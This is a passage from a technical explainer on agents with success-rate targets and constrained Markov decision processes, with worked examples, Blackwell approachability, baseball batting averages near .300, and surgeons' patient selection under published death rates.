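| Test | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |

The agent with the exact objective did clearly better on the training years, but on the other years both agents lost most of their performance and did not differ significantly. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the agents learned patterns specific to the years they had trained on. They expect the exact objective to help on new data if more realistic market simulators solve that problem, but the experiment doesn't test this. Although the mapping guarantees that the enlarged MDP has the same best policy as the original problem, five years of prices may not describe the market in which the agent will later invest.

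## Running success-rate targets and the behaviour they produce

An agent with a success-rate target has to reach a set percentage and gains nothing by exceeding it. Its best action therefore depends on how far its success rate so far is from the target, even if every run contains the same number of attempts. If there is a deadline, the agent saves effort when it is ahead and stops trying when it can no longer reach the target. If the tasks never end, it can hold its success rate at the target by working carefully when the rate is too low and quickly when it is too high.

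### Two successes in three tasks

Suppose an agent has three tasks and is paid 1 if it completes at least two of them, and nothing otherwise. It can do each task carefully or quickly. Careful work succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs 0.2, while quick work succeeds with probability 0.5 and is free. The agent maximizes its expected payment minus expected costs.

The agent only needs to keep track of the number of tasks left, $k$, and the number of successes it still needs, $m$. Let $V(k,m)$ be the most it can expect from that point on. If $m=0$, the payment is certain and the agent can do the remaining tasks quickly at no cost, so $V=1$. If $m>k$, the target is out of reach and $V=0$. In all other cases,

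$$V(k,m)=\max\begin{cases}0.9\,V(k-1,m-1)+0.1\,V(k-1,m)-0.2 & \text{(careful)}\\[2pt] 0.5\,V(k-1,m-1)+0.5\,V(k-1,m) & \text{(quick)}\end{cases}$$

The calculation starts with the last task. If the agent needs one success from one task, careful work is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 and quick work 0.50. With two tasks left and one success needed, quick work gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85. Careful work gives 0.77, because it always subtracts 0.2, while an agent that fails at quick work still has a second chance. The other two cases are calculated in the same way.

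| Tasks left, successes needed | Quick | Careful | Best value | Value of a success now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| (2, 2) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| (3, 2) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

The agent does the first task quickly. If that task fails, the agent works carefully for as long as it can still reach the target. If it succeeds, the agent does the second task quickly as well, and works carefully on the third only if the second fails. After two successes or two failures, the remaining task no longer affects the payment, so the agent does it quickly. This plan reaches the target with probability 0.88 and costs 0.24 on average, which leaves 0.64.

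These choices depend on how much a success at the current task is worth, which the last column shows. This is the agent's expected payoff after succeeding minus its expected payoff after failing, $V(k-1,m-1)-V(k-1,m)$. Careful work raises the chance of success by 0.4 but subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than 0.5. After a first success, another is worth 0.30, because the agent would probably reach the target anyway. After a first failure, a success is worth 0.70, because a second failure would put the target out of reach.

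The agent can also work less carefully while it can still meet the target. If the contract required all three tasks to succeed, a success at the first would be worth only 0.43, because the agent would still need two more. The agent would therefore do the first task quickly and become careful only if it succeeded. This plan is worth 0.215, compared with 0.187 for working carefully from the start.

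### What the agent gains by using its record

An agent that ignores its results can at most decide in advance how many of the three tasks to do carefully.

| Careful tasks | Chance of reaching the target | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90.0% | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 0.6 | 0.37 |

The best such plan is worth 0.50. Choosing between plans at random gives an average of their values, so it can't improve on this. The agent gains 0.14 by using its record, because it takes care only when care makes enough difference. It has almost the same chance of success as with two careful tasks, but does only 1.2 tasks carefully on average.

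The plan depends on the agent's history, but it is time-consistent under whole-record evaluation. As with a plan that maximizes the expected ratio, this is because the agent maximizes the expected value of a number that each complete run determines. Here, that number is the payment minus the costs.

If the agent applied the two-thirds requirement only to the tasks still ahead, its plan would change. With two tasks left, it would need both to succeed, since one of two is only 50 percent. It would therefore do the second task carefully even if the first had succeeded, and the last task carefully regardless of earlier results. Every run would then have one quick task and two careful ones. This plan is worth 0.50 by the original criterion, so the agent would lose the whole benefit of remembering its record.

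### The threshold causes the dependence

The agent makes three attempts in every run, so it can't influence the denominator. If its payment were simply its success rate, each success would add 1/3 to the payment, whatever the agent's record. Careful work would then raise the expected payment by 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13, which is less than its cost of 0.2. The agent would therefore do all three tasks quickly, regardless of its earlier results.

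The threshold changes this because a success's effect on the payment depends on how many successes came before it. Going from one success to two raises the payment from 0 to 1, while going from zero to one or from two to three doesn't change it. The agent therefore has to know how many successes it already has, even though the denominator is fixed.

Thresholds can have similar effects without a ratio. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2014) analyzed more than 9.5 million marathon finishing times and found that they bunch at round numbers. A finishing time is a total, but a runner who wants to finish within four hours has the same reason as the agent to care how close the target is.

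If the agent can also choose how many attempts to make, whether it should attempt a task depends on its record and the target. Suppose the earlier agent that can attempt or skip easy and hard tasks needs a success rate of 80 percent and has one task left. With 16 successes in 20 attempts, it has exactly 80 percent, so it should skip even an easy task, because a failure would lower its rate to 16/21, or 76 percent. With 15 successes in 19 attempts, it has 79 percent and should attempt even a hard task, because skipping would leave it below the target, while a success would raise its rate to 16/20, or 80 percent.

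### Taking risks when behind

A target can also make the agent prefer an uncertain result to a certain one with the same average. Suppose it has to complete 16 of 20 tasks and is halfway through. For the last ten tasks, it can use a steady method that completes exactly seven, or a gamble that is equally likely to complete four or all ten and so also averages seven.

| Successes in the first ten tasks | Steady method | Gamble |
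|---|---|---|
| 9 | Reaches the target for certain | Reaches it with probability 1/2 |
| 6 | Misses it for certain | Reaches it with probability 1/2 |
| 5 | Misses it for certain | Misses it for certain |

With nine successes, the agent should avoid the gamble, which can only reduce its chance of reaching the target, but with six, it can reach the target only by gambling. It would then accept even a gamble that is equally likely to complete all or none of the last ten tasks, although this completes only five on average. Missing the target by twelve tasks is no worse under this objective than missing it by two, so the agent can ignore how bad the worse outcome is. With five successes, neither method can reach the target, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

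### Holding a success rate forever

Suppose the tasks never end and the agent has to maintain a long-run success rate of 80 percent, using the same two methods as before. Quick work alone would give 50 percent, and careful work alone would give 90 percent at a cost of 0.2 per task. A simple feedback rule meets the target at a lower cost than always working carefully. Under this rule, the agent works quickly when its success rate so far is above 80 percent and carefully otherwise.

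To see why this works, let $S=N-0.8D$ be the agent's surplus, the number of successes beyond what the target requires. This is the expression $N-\lambda D$ from Dinkelbach's method, with $\lambda$ set to the target of 0.8. A success raises the surplus by 0.2 and a failure lowers it by 0.8. Careful work therefore raises it by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.1 per task on average, and quick work lowers it by 0.3. The rule uses careful work when the surplus is zero or negative and quick work when it is positive, so the surplus tends to move back toward zero.

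Since the success rate is $0.8+S/D$ and $D$ keeps growing, the rate converges to 0.8. In the long run the average change in the surplus must be zero. If $q$ is the share of quick work, then

$$0.1(1-q)-0.3q=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\tfrac14.$$

The agent works quickly on a quarter of its tasks, and its average cost is 0.15 per task. No policy that meets the 0.8 target has a lower average cost, because working quickly on a fraction $q$ of tasks gives a success rate of $0.9-0.4q$, which falls below 0.8 if $q$ is greater than 1/4.

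The agent could also achieve this rate by choosing quick work with probability 1/4 at every task, without looking at its record. But to find the right probability, it has to know how often each method succeeds. If careful work succeeded only 85 percent of the time, the same probability would give a success rate of about 76 percent. The feedback rule would still hold the rate at 80 percent, because the agent would automatically use quick work less often, in one of every seven tasks. The rule fails only if careful work no longer succeeds often enough to restore the surplus.

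The drawback is that the agent can save up successes and use them to justify a long period of poor work. After 900 successes in 1,000 tasks, it has 100 more than the 80 percent target requires. Each quick task reduces this surplus by 0.3 on average, so the agent can work quickly on about 333 tasks in a row before its success rate falls to 80 percent. If it starts with 700 successes in 1,000 tasks, it has to work carefully on about 1,000 tasks to catch up. The long-run rate is 80 percent in either case, but someone whose task comes during the quick period has only a 50 percent chance of success.

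### Approachability

The feedback rule is a simple case of a theorem that Blackwell (1956) proved in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*. The theorem is about repeated games whose payoffs have several components, for example one number for success and another for cost. In each round, a player and an opponent choose actions that together determine the payoff. A set of payoffs is approachable if the player can make the average payoff converge to the set with probability one, whatever the opponent does.

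Suppose the set is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every straight line between two of its points. It is then approachable if and only if the player has a suitable action for every flat boundary that has the whole set on one side. The action, which may be a lottery, must keep the expected payoff on the same side as the set or on the boundary itself, whatever the opponent does.

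The player can also use the test to choose actions. When the average payoff is outside the set, the player finds the point in the set nearest to the average and draws the boundary through it, perpendicular to the line joining the two points. The player then chooses an action whose expected payoff is on the set's side of the boundary, so each new payoff tends to move the average closer to the set.

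With a single success rate, the boundary is the number 0.8. When the agent's rate is below 0.8, it can choose careful work, which has an expected success rate above 0.8. If it wants to hold the rate at exactly 0.8 and is above it, it can choose quick work, which has an expected success rate below 0.8. The opponent can represent anything the agent doesn't control, such as the difficulty of the tasks. The agent can keep its rate from settling below 80 percent even if someone chooses the tasks to make it fail, provided that careful work succeeds with probability at least 0.8 on every task.

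The proof in this case needs only one line of algebra. If the next task changes the surplus by $X$, which is either 0.2 or −0.8, then

$$(S+X)^2=S^2+2SX+X^2.$$

The feedback rule makes the middle term zero or negative on average, because $X$ tends to have the opposite sign from $S$. The last term averages 0.1 for careful work and 0.34 for quick work. After $t$ tasks, the average of $S^2$ is therefore at most $0.34t$, so the root-mean-square gap between the success rate and the target is at most about $0.58/\sqrt t$. That bound is 5.8 percentage points after 100 tasks and 0.58 after 10,000. The actual gap shrinks faster here, because the average pull toward zero doesn't weaken as the surplus gets smaller.

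According to Que-sais je? (2017), a blog post on the theorem, one version of the strategy guarantees that, with high probability, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, but Blackwell's original strategy does not. The post also describes an application to forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which it predicted a 70 percent chance of rain. Each forecast value has its own success-rate target, and the forecaster must meet all of them at once.

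Having several targets makes the choice less obvious. Suppose the agent needs a success rate of at least 80 percent and an average cost of at most 0.16. It can meet both targets by doing between 75 and 80 percent of its tasks carefully. If its success rate is too low by $a$ and its average cost too high by $b$, Blackwell's approach leads it to choose the method with the larger value of

$$a\times\text{chance of success}-b\times\text{cost}.$$

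For $a=0.02$ and $b=0.01$, careful work scores 0.016 and quick work 0.010, so the agent works carefully. For $a=0.005$ and $b=0.02$, careful work scores 0.0005 and quick work 0.0025, so it works quickly. The agent's record determines $b/a$, the most success it would give up to avoid one unit of cost. If the cost limit were 0.14, the agent could do at most 70 percent of its tasks carefully and would succeed at no more than 78 percent, so no strategy could meet both targets.

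### Baseball players near .300

Baseball is a natural test of these predictions. A player's batting average is hits divided by at-bats, and .300 is a traditional mark of a good hitter. A batter who lets enough bad pitches go by earns a walk, which counts as neither a hit nor an at-bat. A player can therefore decline attempts to some extent, and can also stop playing before the season ends.

Pope and Simonsohn (*Round Numbers as Goals*, 2011) found that professional baseball players change their behavior as the season ends, in order to finish with a batting average just above .300 instead of just below. According to The Bulletin's *Sniffing .300, hitters hunker down on their final chances* (2010), they examined players from 1975 to 2008 with at least 200 at-bats. The 127 players who entered their last plate appearance at .299 or .300 batted .463 in it. None of the 61 who entered at .299 drew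 a walk, which would have left their average unchanged.

Victor Martinez, one of the players in the article, began his last plate appearance of 2007 with an average of .299465 (168 hits in 561 at-bats). He later said he would have taken a walk only if the pitch had been in the dirt or over his head. He got a hit and finished at .301. David Ortiz reached .300 during the last game of an earlier season. He walked in his next plate appearance, and his manager then replaced him so that his average could not fall below .300.

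Scott and Birnbaum (2010), in *Do Motivated Players Have Higher Batting Averages?*, argue that the .463 figure mostly reflects when players stop playing, rather than much better hitting when a target is close. A player who needs one more hit and gets it may sit out the rest of the season, which makes that hit his last at-bat. If he makes an out, he usually bats again, so the out is not in the sample of last at-bats.

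They illustrate this with imaginary players who have a 30 percent chance of a hit in every at-bat. Each can have up to 12 at-bats and earns a bonus for an average of at least .300 over ten or more. A player with 3 hits in 10 at-bats stops, and everyone else continues to 12. Of every 1,000 players, about 80 have 2 hits in 9 at-bats, then get a third and stop. Another 70 enter their twelfth at-bat with 3 hits in 11, and 21 of them get a hit. Among players who could reach .300 in their last at-bat, the average is therefore 101/150, or .673, although nobody has become a better hitter. (Scott and Birnbaum give .466, but this includes players who would already have stopped at 3 in 10.)

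In records from 1975 to 2008, Scott and Birnbaum found 121 final plate appearances late in the season in which a hit would have lifted the player to .300. The players batted .491 in these appearances. In 50 cases the player's season appeared to end early because a pinch runner or pinch hitter replaced him or he sat out the remaining games. Without these cases the average was .299, but this figure is also biased because the excluded at-bats were mostly hits.

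Their better test selects plate appearances before the result is known. In the last two games of the season, players who could reach .300 with a hit had 155 hits in 517 at-bats, almost exactly .300. Players who were at .300 or above but would fall below it with an out batted .297. The statistical uncertainty in the larger group is about 20 points of batting average, so the results are consistent with a small effect of motivation but not with an increase to .463.

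The target affects players' final averages. Bill James Online counts 195 players in baseball history who finished a season at .300 with at least 400 plate appearances, against 107 at .299. In Pope and Simonsohn's sample the ratio was about four to one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Students Are More Likely to Retake the SAT if Their Score Ends* attributes the difference to decisions about whether to walk or swing, and whether to let a pinch hitter take over. In terms of the three-task example, batters apparently don't have a more careful method to save for when it matters. They influence their average mainly by choosing which attempts to make.

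Nakamura (2019), in *Do round numbers always become reference points?*, repeated the analysis with season records from 2005 to 2018. He also compared players who had enough at-bats for an official batting average with those who did not.

| League and players | Finished at .299 | Finished at .300 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, official average | 2 | 23 |
| Japan, too few at-bats | 1 | 5 |
| Major League Baseball, official average | 13 | 48 |
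| Major League Baseball, too few at-bats | 9 | 9 |

In both leagues, Nakamura found a statistically significant jump at .300 only among players with an official average. This suggests that players respond to the benefit of reaching .300, which is smaller if the average doesn't count as an official record. Players without enough at-bats may also choose not to stop at .300 because they want to qualify. However, the groups without an official average are small, especially in Japan, so the data don't rule out a weaker effect among them.

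### Surgeons with a published death rate

When surgeons improve their success rate by choosing patients, the patients they decline may suffer. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 healthier patients, 2 percent of whom die, and 20 sicker ones, 10 percent of whom die. Its overall death rate after surgery is 3.6 percent. If the hospital stops operating on the sicker patients, that rate falls to 2 percent. But if 20 percent of the sicker patients die without surgery, deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 5.6 on average.

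In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues studied this problem in New York and Pennsylvania, which began to publish death rates from heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. New York first released results for each hospital and later for each surgeon, while Pennsylvania released both from the start. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were. Neither set a fixed percentage to reach, so this was not strictly a success-rate target, but hospitals and surgeons had an incentive to keep a running ratio low.

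Dranove and colleagues needed a group of patients that hospitals could not select, so that they could distinguish better surgery from easier patients. They chose heart attack patients, who usually arrive as emergencies. Surgeons have more control over who receives bypass surgery because it is generally planned. The data covered elderly patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance program, from 1987 to 1994. Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients had been by their hospital use in the year before treatment, then compared changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country.

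| Estimated effect of publishing death rates | Patients who had bypass surgery | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital spending in the year before treatment | 3.9 to 5.3% lower | 1.6 to 3.4% higher |
| Deaths within a year | 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points lower | About 0.45 points higher, weak evidence |

Dranove and colleagues reproduced the improvement in survival among patients who had surgery, but attribute it to a shift toward healthier patients. Several earlier studies had concluded from this improvement that publishing the rates saved lives. Heart attack patients as a whole had no similar improvement in survival, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about half a percentage point.

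Providers both added easy cases and avoided hard ones. A heart attack patient's chance of bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent, and the increase came entirely from patients who had not been in the hospital during the previous year. Sicker patients became less likely to have angioplasty, an alternative treatment that opens a blocked artery, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. When Dranove and colleagues used only neighboring states for comparison, sicker patients also became about one percentage point less likely to have bypass surgery.

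Surgeons' accounts support this interpretation. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63 percent of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier bypass patients because of the published rates, and 59 percent of cardiologists reported more difficulty finding a surgeon for severely ill patients. The selection also seems to depend on whether the public sees the results. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke that found selection when the results were public, as Dranove and colleagues had.

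Adjusting the rates for illness did not remove the incentive. Doctors know more about a patient than the people who calculate the adjustment, so they can still choose patients who are healthier than they look in the data. Even if the adjustment is correct on average, results are less predictable for sicker patients. A surgeon with few patients may fear that one or two deaths will hurt their reputation more than the same number of unexpected recoveries would help it.

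Some severely ill heart attack patients seem to have found more suitable hospitals after publication, since teaching hospitals treated a larger share of them. The study covers only the first few years, and its conclusions depend on the assumption that heart care in the two states would otherwise have followed the national trend. Dranove and colleagues conclude that publishing the rates reduced patients' welfare in the short run but may have had larger benefits later.

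### When a principal should want this behavior

Whether an agent should respond to its record depends on what its principal, the person or organization it works for, wants. Suppose a machine has three parts and runs if at least two of them work. Once two parts work, the third adds nothing, so effort on it is wasted. The three-task agent is then doing what the principal needs, and forbidding it to use its record would lower the expected value from 0.64 to 0.50.

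If the three tasks belong to three different customers, the same behavior is a defect. The third customer gets a 90 percent chance of success if the agent still needs one more success, but only 50 percent if it already has two or can no longer reach two. In 30 percent of runs, the last task doesn't affect the payment, even though it matters just as much to the customer.

The loss can be large if each success has its own value. On average, the agent completes 1.98 tasks and uses 0.24 units of effort. If each success is worth 1 to the principal, the net value is 1.98 − 0.24 = 1.74, while working carefully every time gives 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1. If each success is worth only 1/3, quick work is always better, and the agent wastes effort whenever it is careful. A target can therefore lead the agent to take too little care on some tasks and too much on others.

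A larger bonus doesn't solve this. It makes the agent careful in more situations, but its size has no effect once two successes have secured the bonus or two failures have ruled it out. A fixed payment for each success avoids the problem because every task then has the same value. With a payment above 0.5, this agent would always work carefully. However, the principal has to choose the payment well, and this scheme no longer guarantees a particular success rate.

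The principal faces a trade-off in choosing the period over which to measure the rate. A short period prevents the agent from saving up hundreds of successes and then working quickly for a long time, but it creates more deadlines at which the agent can be safely ahead or hopelessly behind. With a single endless record, the agent always has time to recover from a bad start, so it never has a reason to give up, but after a good start the agent can let quality fall for longer.

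Changing the denominator is the more direct remedy for the selection of easy cases. Dranove and colleagues found the harm by counting all heart attack patients instead of only those who had surgery. If the success rate covers everyone who might need treatment, surgeons gain less by turning patients away, because those patients still count. A principal may not want this change if declining hard cases is part of the agent's job, as when a doctor correctly judges that an operation would do more harm than good. Even then, the principal needs to know what happens to declined cases, which a success rate among attempts does not include.

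## When randomizing improves the result

An agent that maximizes the ratio of two expected totals gains nothing by randomizing, because some fixed rule always attains the best ratio. Randomizing can help when the denominator grows more than proportionally with the agent's average cost, or when the agent has to keep a ratio above some level while maximizing something else. Over a long run, the agent can often rotate through actions in a fixed order instead of randomizing, because it only needs a mixture of actions.

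### The geometric test

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the possible discounted occupancy measures are exactly the weighted averages of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures. Whether randomizing helps therefore depends on how the score varies between the deterministic policies' measures.

Suppose the numerator is a positive expected reward, which is linear in the occupancy measure. If the denominator is linear or concave, the best score is at a corner, for the same reason as with expected risk raised to a power of at most 1. If the denominator is convex, a mixture of two policies can have a smaller denominator than the average of theirs, so the mixture can score higher than either policy.

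Squaring the expected cost gives a convex denominator. Suppose one action has reward 0.5 and cost 1.5, and another has reward 3 and cost 4. The agent takes the second with probability $q$.

| $q$ | Expected reward | Expected cost | Reward / cost | Reward / cost² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.429 | 0.245 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.636 | 0.231 |
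| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.750 | 0.188 |

The plain ratio keeps rising until the policy always chooses the second action, while the ratio with squared cost is highest at $q=0.2$. If we plot reward against cost, the mixtures form a line segment between the two actions. Policies with the same plain ratio lie on a ray through the origin, and the steepest ray that reaches the segment meets it at the second action. Policies with the same score $t$ under squared cost lie on the parabola $r=tc^2$. The highest parabola that reaches the segment has $t=0.25$ and touches it between the ends, at a cost of 2 and a reward of 1.

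A convex denominator makes such a gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the first action had a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, it would score 1, and any share of the second action would lower the score.

The gain also requires squaring after averaging. If the agent squares the cost of each action and then averages, the denominator at $q=0.2$ is 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 16 = 5. The score is then 0.2, between the scores of the two actions. The denominator is again linear in $q$, so the corner argument applies.

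When the agent makes this choice only once, the lottery is worth 0.25 before the draw, but the action drawn is worth either 0.222 or 0.188. Whichever action comes up, the agent would rather draw again, so an agent that reevaluated the choice after every draw would never act. The plain ratio of expectations can't cause this because it satisfies betweenness, which means a lottery is never better than both of its prizes.

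### A required success rate

A success rate of at least 80 percent is a linear condition on the occupancy measure when the agent calculates the rate from expected totals:

$$\frac{E[N]}{E[D]}\ge0.8\quad\text{is the same as}\quad E[N]-0.8\,E[D]\ge0.$$

Suppose the agent must produce as much as possible while meeting this condition. Careful and quick work succeed with the same probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.5, but careful work now produces 1 unit per task, quick work produces 2, and neither has a cost. The only deterministic rule that meets the target is to work carefully every time, which yields 1 unit per task. The target allows quick work on at most a quarter of the tasks, so the best lottery chooses it with probability $q=1/4$ and yields 1.25 units per task.

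The objective here is linear, so the optimum is still at a corner. But the constraint cuts off part of the original set of policies and creates a new corner at $q=1/4$, where no deterministic rule lies.

An exchange rate can turn the constraint into part of an ordinary sum, as it did for the ratio objective, but here it gives the value of the best policy without identifying the policy. If the agent receives $\mu$ units of output for each success above the target and loses $\mu$ for each one below it, careful work is worth $1+0.1\mu$ per task and quick work $2-0.3\mu$. The agent always works quickly when $\mu$ is below 2.5 and always works carefully when it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, both are worth 1.25, which is the correct optimal value. Every lottery between them is worth the same, so maximizing the sum doesn't distinguish the best lottery from always working quickly, which misses the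 target.

The 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this problem to question the idea that a single reward signal can express every goal. Any ordinary MDP has an optimal deterministic policy. So if every deterministic policy is suboptimal under a constraint, no reward function on the same states and actions can make the constrained optimum its only solution.

### Memory instead of chance

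The agent can produce just as much without a lottery by repeating a cycle of three careful tasks and one quick one. Each four-task cycle yields 5 units and an expected 3 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.2 successes, so the long-run success rate is 80 percent and the output is 1.25 units per task. The agent only has to remember its place in the cycle.

The cycle is also more predictable. In 100 tasks it contains exactly 25 quick ones, while the number of quick tasks under the lottery has a standard deviation of about 4.

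In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Ross (1989) proves that a rotation of this kind is optimal for long-run averages with one constraint if every deterministic policy gives the process a single recurrent class. He conjectures that the same holds for a steering policy, which depends on the entire past but needs little more storage than a fixed rule. The feedback rule for holding a success rate works similarly.

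*Dual-Regime Absorbing Markov Chain Theory in Remote Estimation* (2026) looks for the best times to send updates to a remote receiver under a limit on the average transmission cost. It uses steering when no deterministic policy meets the limit exactly. The method takes one policy on each side of the limit and, after each cycle, chooses between them according to the sampling rate so far.

An algorithm can also alternate between deterministic rules unintentionally. Many learning algorithms adjust the policy and the multiplier $\mu$ together, raising $\mu$ when the policy misses the target and lowering it otherwise. In a simulation with one state and two actions, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* finds that the policy converges to the right lottery if $\mu$ adjusts much faster than the policy. If the policy adjusts faster, it keeps swinging between the two deterministic rules. The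 post claims that the policy adjusts faster in nearly all published algorithms of this type, but it doesn't fully analyze the case where $\mu$ adjusts faster.

The swings are a problem for someone who wants to stop training and keep the final policy, but the agent's behavior over time can still be close to optimal. In the example, if the price changes in proportion to how far the chance of success is from 0.8, the price can stay near 2.5 only if the agent does three careful tasks for every quick one, as in the cycle.

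### How many lotteries the constraints require

With more states and constraints, the agent still needs little randomization. Ross proves that for $K$ constraints on long-run averages, some optimal stationary policy randomizes in at most $K$ states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends the limit of $K$ randomizations to processes with countably infinitely many states.

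The limit follows from counting the equations in the linear program for the occupancy measure. For long-run averages, there is one balance equation per state, one of which follows from the others, and one equation that makes the shares add up to 1, so $|S|$ equations are independent. The constraints add $K$ more. A corner of the feasible set has at most one positive entry per independent constraint, so at most $|S|+K$ in total. If the agent visits every state, each state uses at least one of these entries, which leaves at most $K$ for additional actions.

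In the example with careful and quick work, there is one state and one constraint, so two actions are enough however many working methods the agent has. With two constraints, the agent might need three actions in one state, or two actions in each of two states. The same number of actions is enough if the agent maximizes a ratio of expectations instead of output, because the best ratio is still at a corner of the feasible set. A constraint on variance isn't linear in the occupancy measure, so this result doesn't apply to it.

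Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the standard book on the subject, gives corresponding theorems for totals of discounted rewards. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies them to trials that assign patients to treatments partly based on earlier results. The number of random actions is again at most the number of constraints.

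Sometimes the criterion itself requires the agent to randomize, even when no outside limit applies. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies agents that maximize the average of their lowest rewards. The linear program has at most $|S|+2$ independent constraints, so a basic solution has at most $|S|+2$ positive entries. An auxiliary variable always uses one of them. That leaves at most $|S|+1$ for actions, so the agent may have to randomize in one state.

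### When the agent draws the lottery

For discounted totals, the agent can randomize just once, at the start. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) shows that with $K$ constraints, the agent can draw one of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies and follow it forever. The paper also shows that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

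The initial draw gives the same expected totals as randomizing along the way, but individual runs can have very different results. In the example, the agent would work quickly forever with probability 1/4 and carefully forever otherwise. The expected success rate is 80 percent, as required, but a quarter of runs have a long-run rate of 50 percent and the rest have 90 percent. If the agent instead chooses separately for each task, almost every run has a long-run rate of 80 percent.

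Discounting also lets the agent randomize just once. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves that some optimal policy follows a fixed rule from a certain time onward. Before then, the policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic policy would, counted over all time-state pairs.

Suppose each task in the example counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the agent has to give quick work a quarter of the total weight. Both of these plans are optimal and use one lottery:

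- The agent works quickly on the first two tasks, quickly on the third with probability 0.74, and carefully on every task after that.
- The agent works carefully on the first 13 tasks, quickly on the next with probability 0.84, and quickly on every task after that.

The first plan leads to a long-run success rate of 90 percent and the second to 50 percent, although both have a discounted rate of exactly 80 percent. A discounted constraint therefore does little to determine the long-run success rate. If discounting is so strong that only the first task matters, memory can't replace the lottery, because no later task can balance the first.

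### When lotteries are unacceptable

A website might not want to randomly choose what each visitor sees, because this makes its decisions harder to explain and reproduce. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

Ruling out randomization can make the problem much harder. The linear program finds the best randomized policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy under constraints on expected totals is NP-hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that even checking whether a deterministic policy can meet the constraints is NP-hard. In the proof, the states are $n$ towns and the actions are one-way roads. The agent receives 1 each time it leaves its home town, with each step discounted by 1/2, and two constraints force its total to be exactly $1/(1-2^{-n})$.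 A deterministic policy has this total only if the agent returns home every $n$ steps, visiting every town once before it returns. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known hard problem.

The 2024 paper gets around this with an approximation algorithm. For a broad class of constraints, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy, and its running time grows only polynomially with the problem size and the required accuracy.

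### How other branches affect the constraint

Like a ratio of expectations, a constraint on expected totals can make the best action depend on events that did not happen. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. In the right state, the agent can only stay, which earns 1 point on each of two scores. In the left state, it can stay and earn nothing, or move, which earns 1 point on the first score and loses 1 on the second. The agent must maximize the first score while keeping the average of the second at zero or above.

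| Chance of starting on the left | Best chance of moving | First score with a lottery | First score without a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 51% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The agent can move from the left state and still meet the constraint only because it might have started on the right. At 51 percent, always moving narrowly violates the constraint, so an agent that cannot randomize has to stay and loses half of its score.

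Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, shows that this dependence can violate Bellman's principle even when the optimal policy is unique. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe his example. The process starts in state $x$ and moves with equal probability to a region it can never leave or to state $y$. At $y$ the agent chooses between two other such regions. Some states in each region are bad, and the expected share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 12.5 percent.

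| Region | How the process gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance from $x$ | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | Action $a$ at $y$ | $10 | At most 5% |
| 3 | Action $b$ at $y$ | $20 | 10% |

From $x$, a plan to take action $b$ gives an expected share of (20 + 10)/2 = 15 percent, which is too high, so the agent must plan to take $a$. But an agent that starts at $y$ can take $b$, since 10 percent is within the limit, and earns twice as much. Remembering the past doesn't remove the conflict, because the few steps before $y$ have no effect on a long-run average. If region 2 had less than 5 percent bad states, the best plan from $x$ would randomize between $a$ and $b$, but an agent that reconsidered at $y$ would still prefer to take $b$ with certainty.

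Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan remains optimal at $y$ if the agent changes the limit there. Half of all runs end up in region 1 with 20 percent bad states, so the other half can have at most 2 × 12.5 − 20 = 5 percent. Under this stricter limit, the agent keeps choosing action $a$. This is like counting the two failures from the heads branch after a coin has landed tails.

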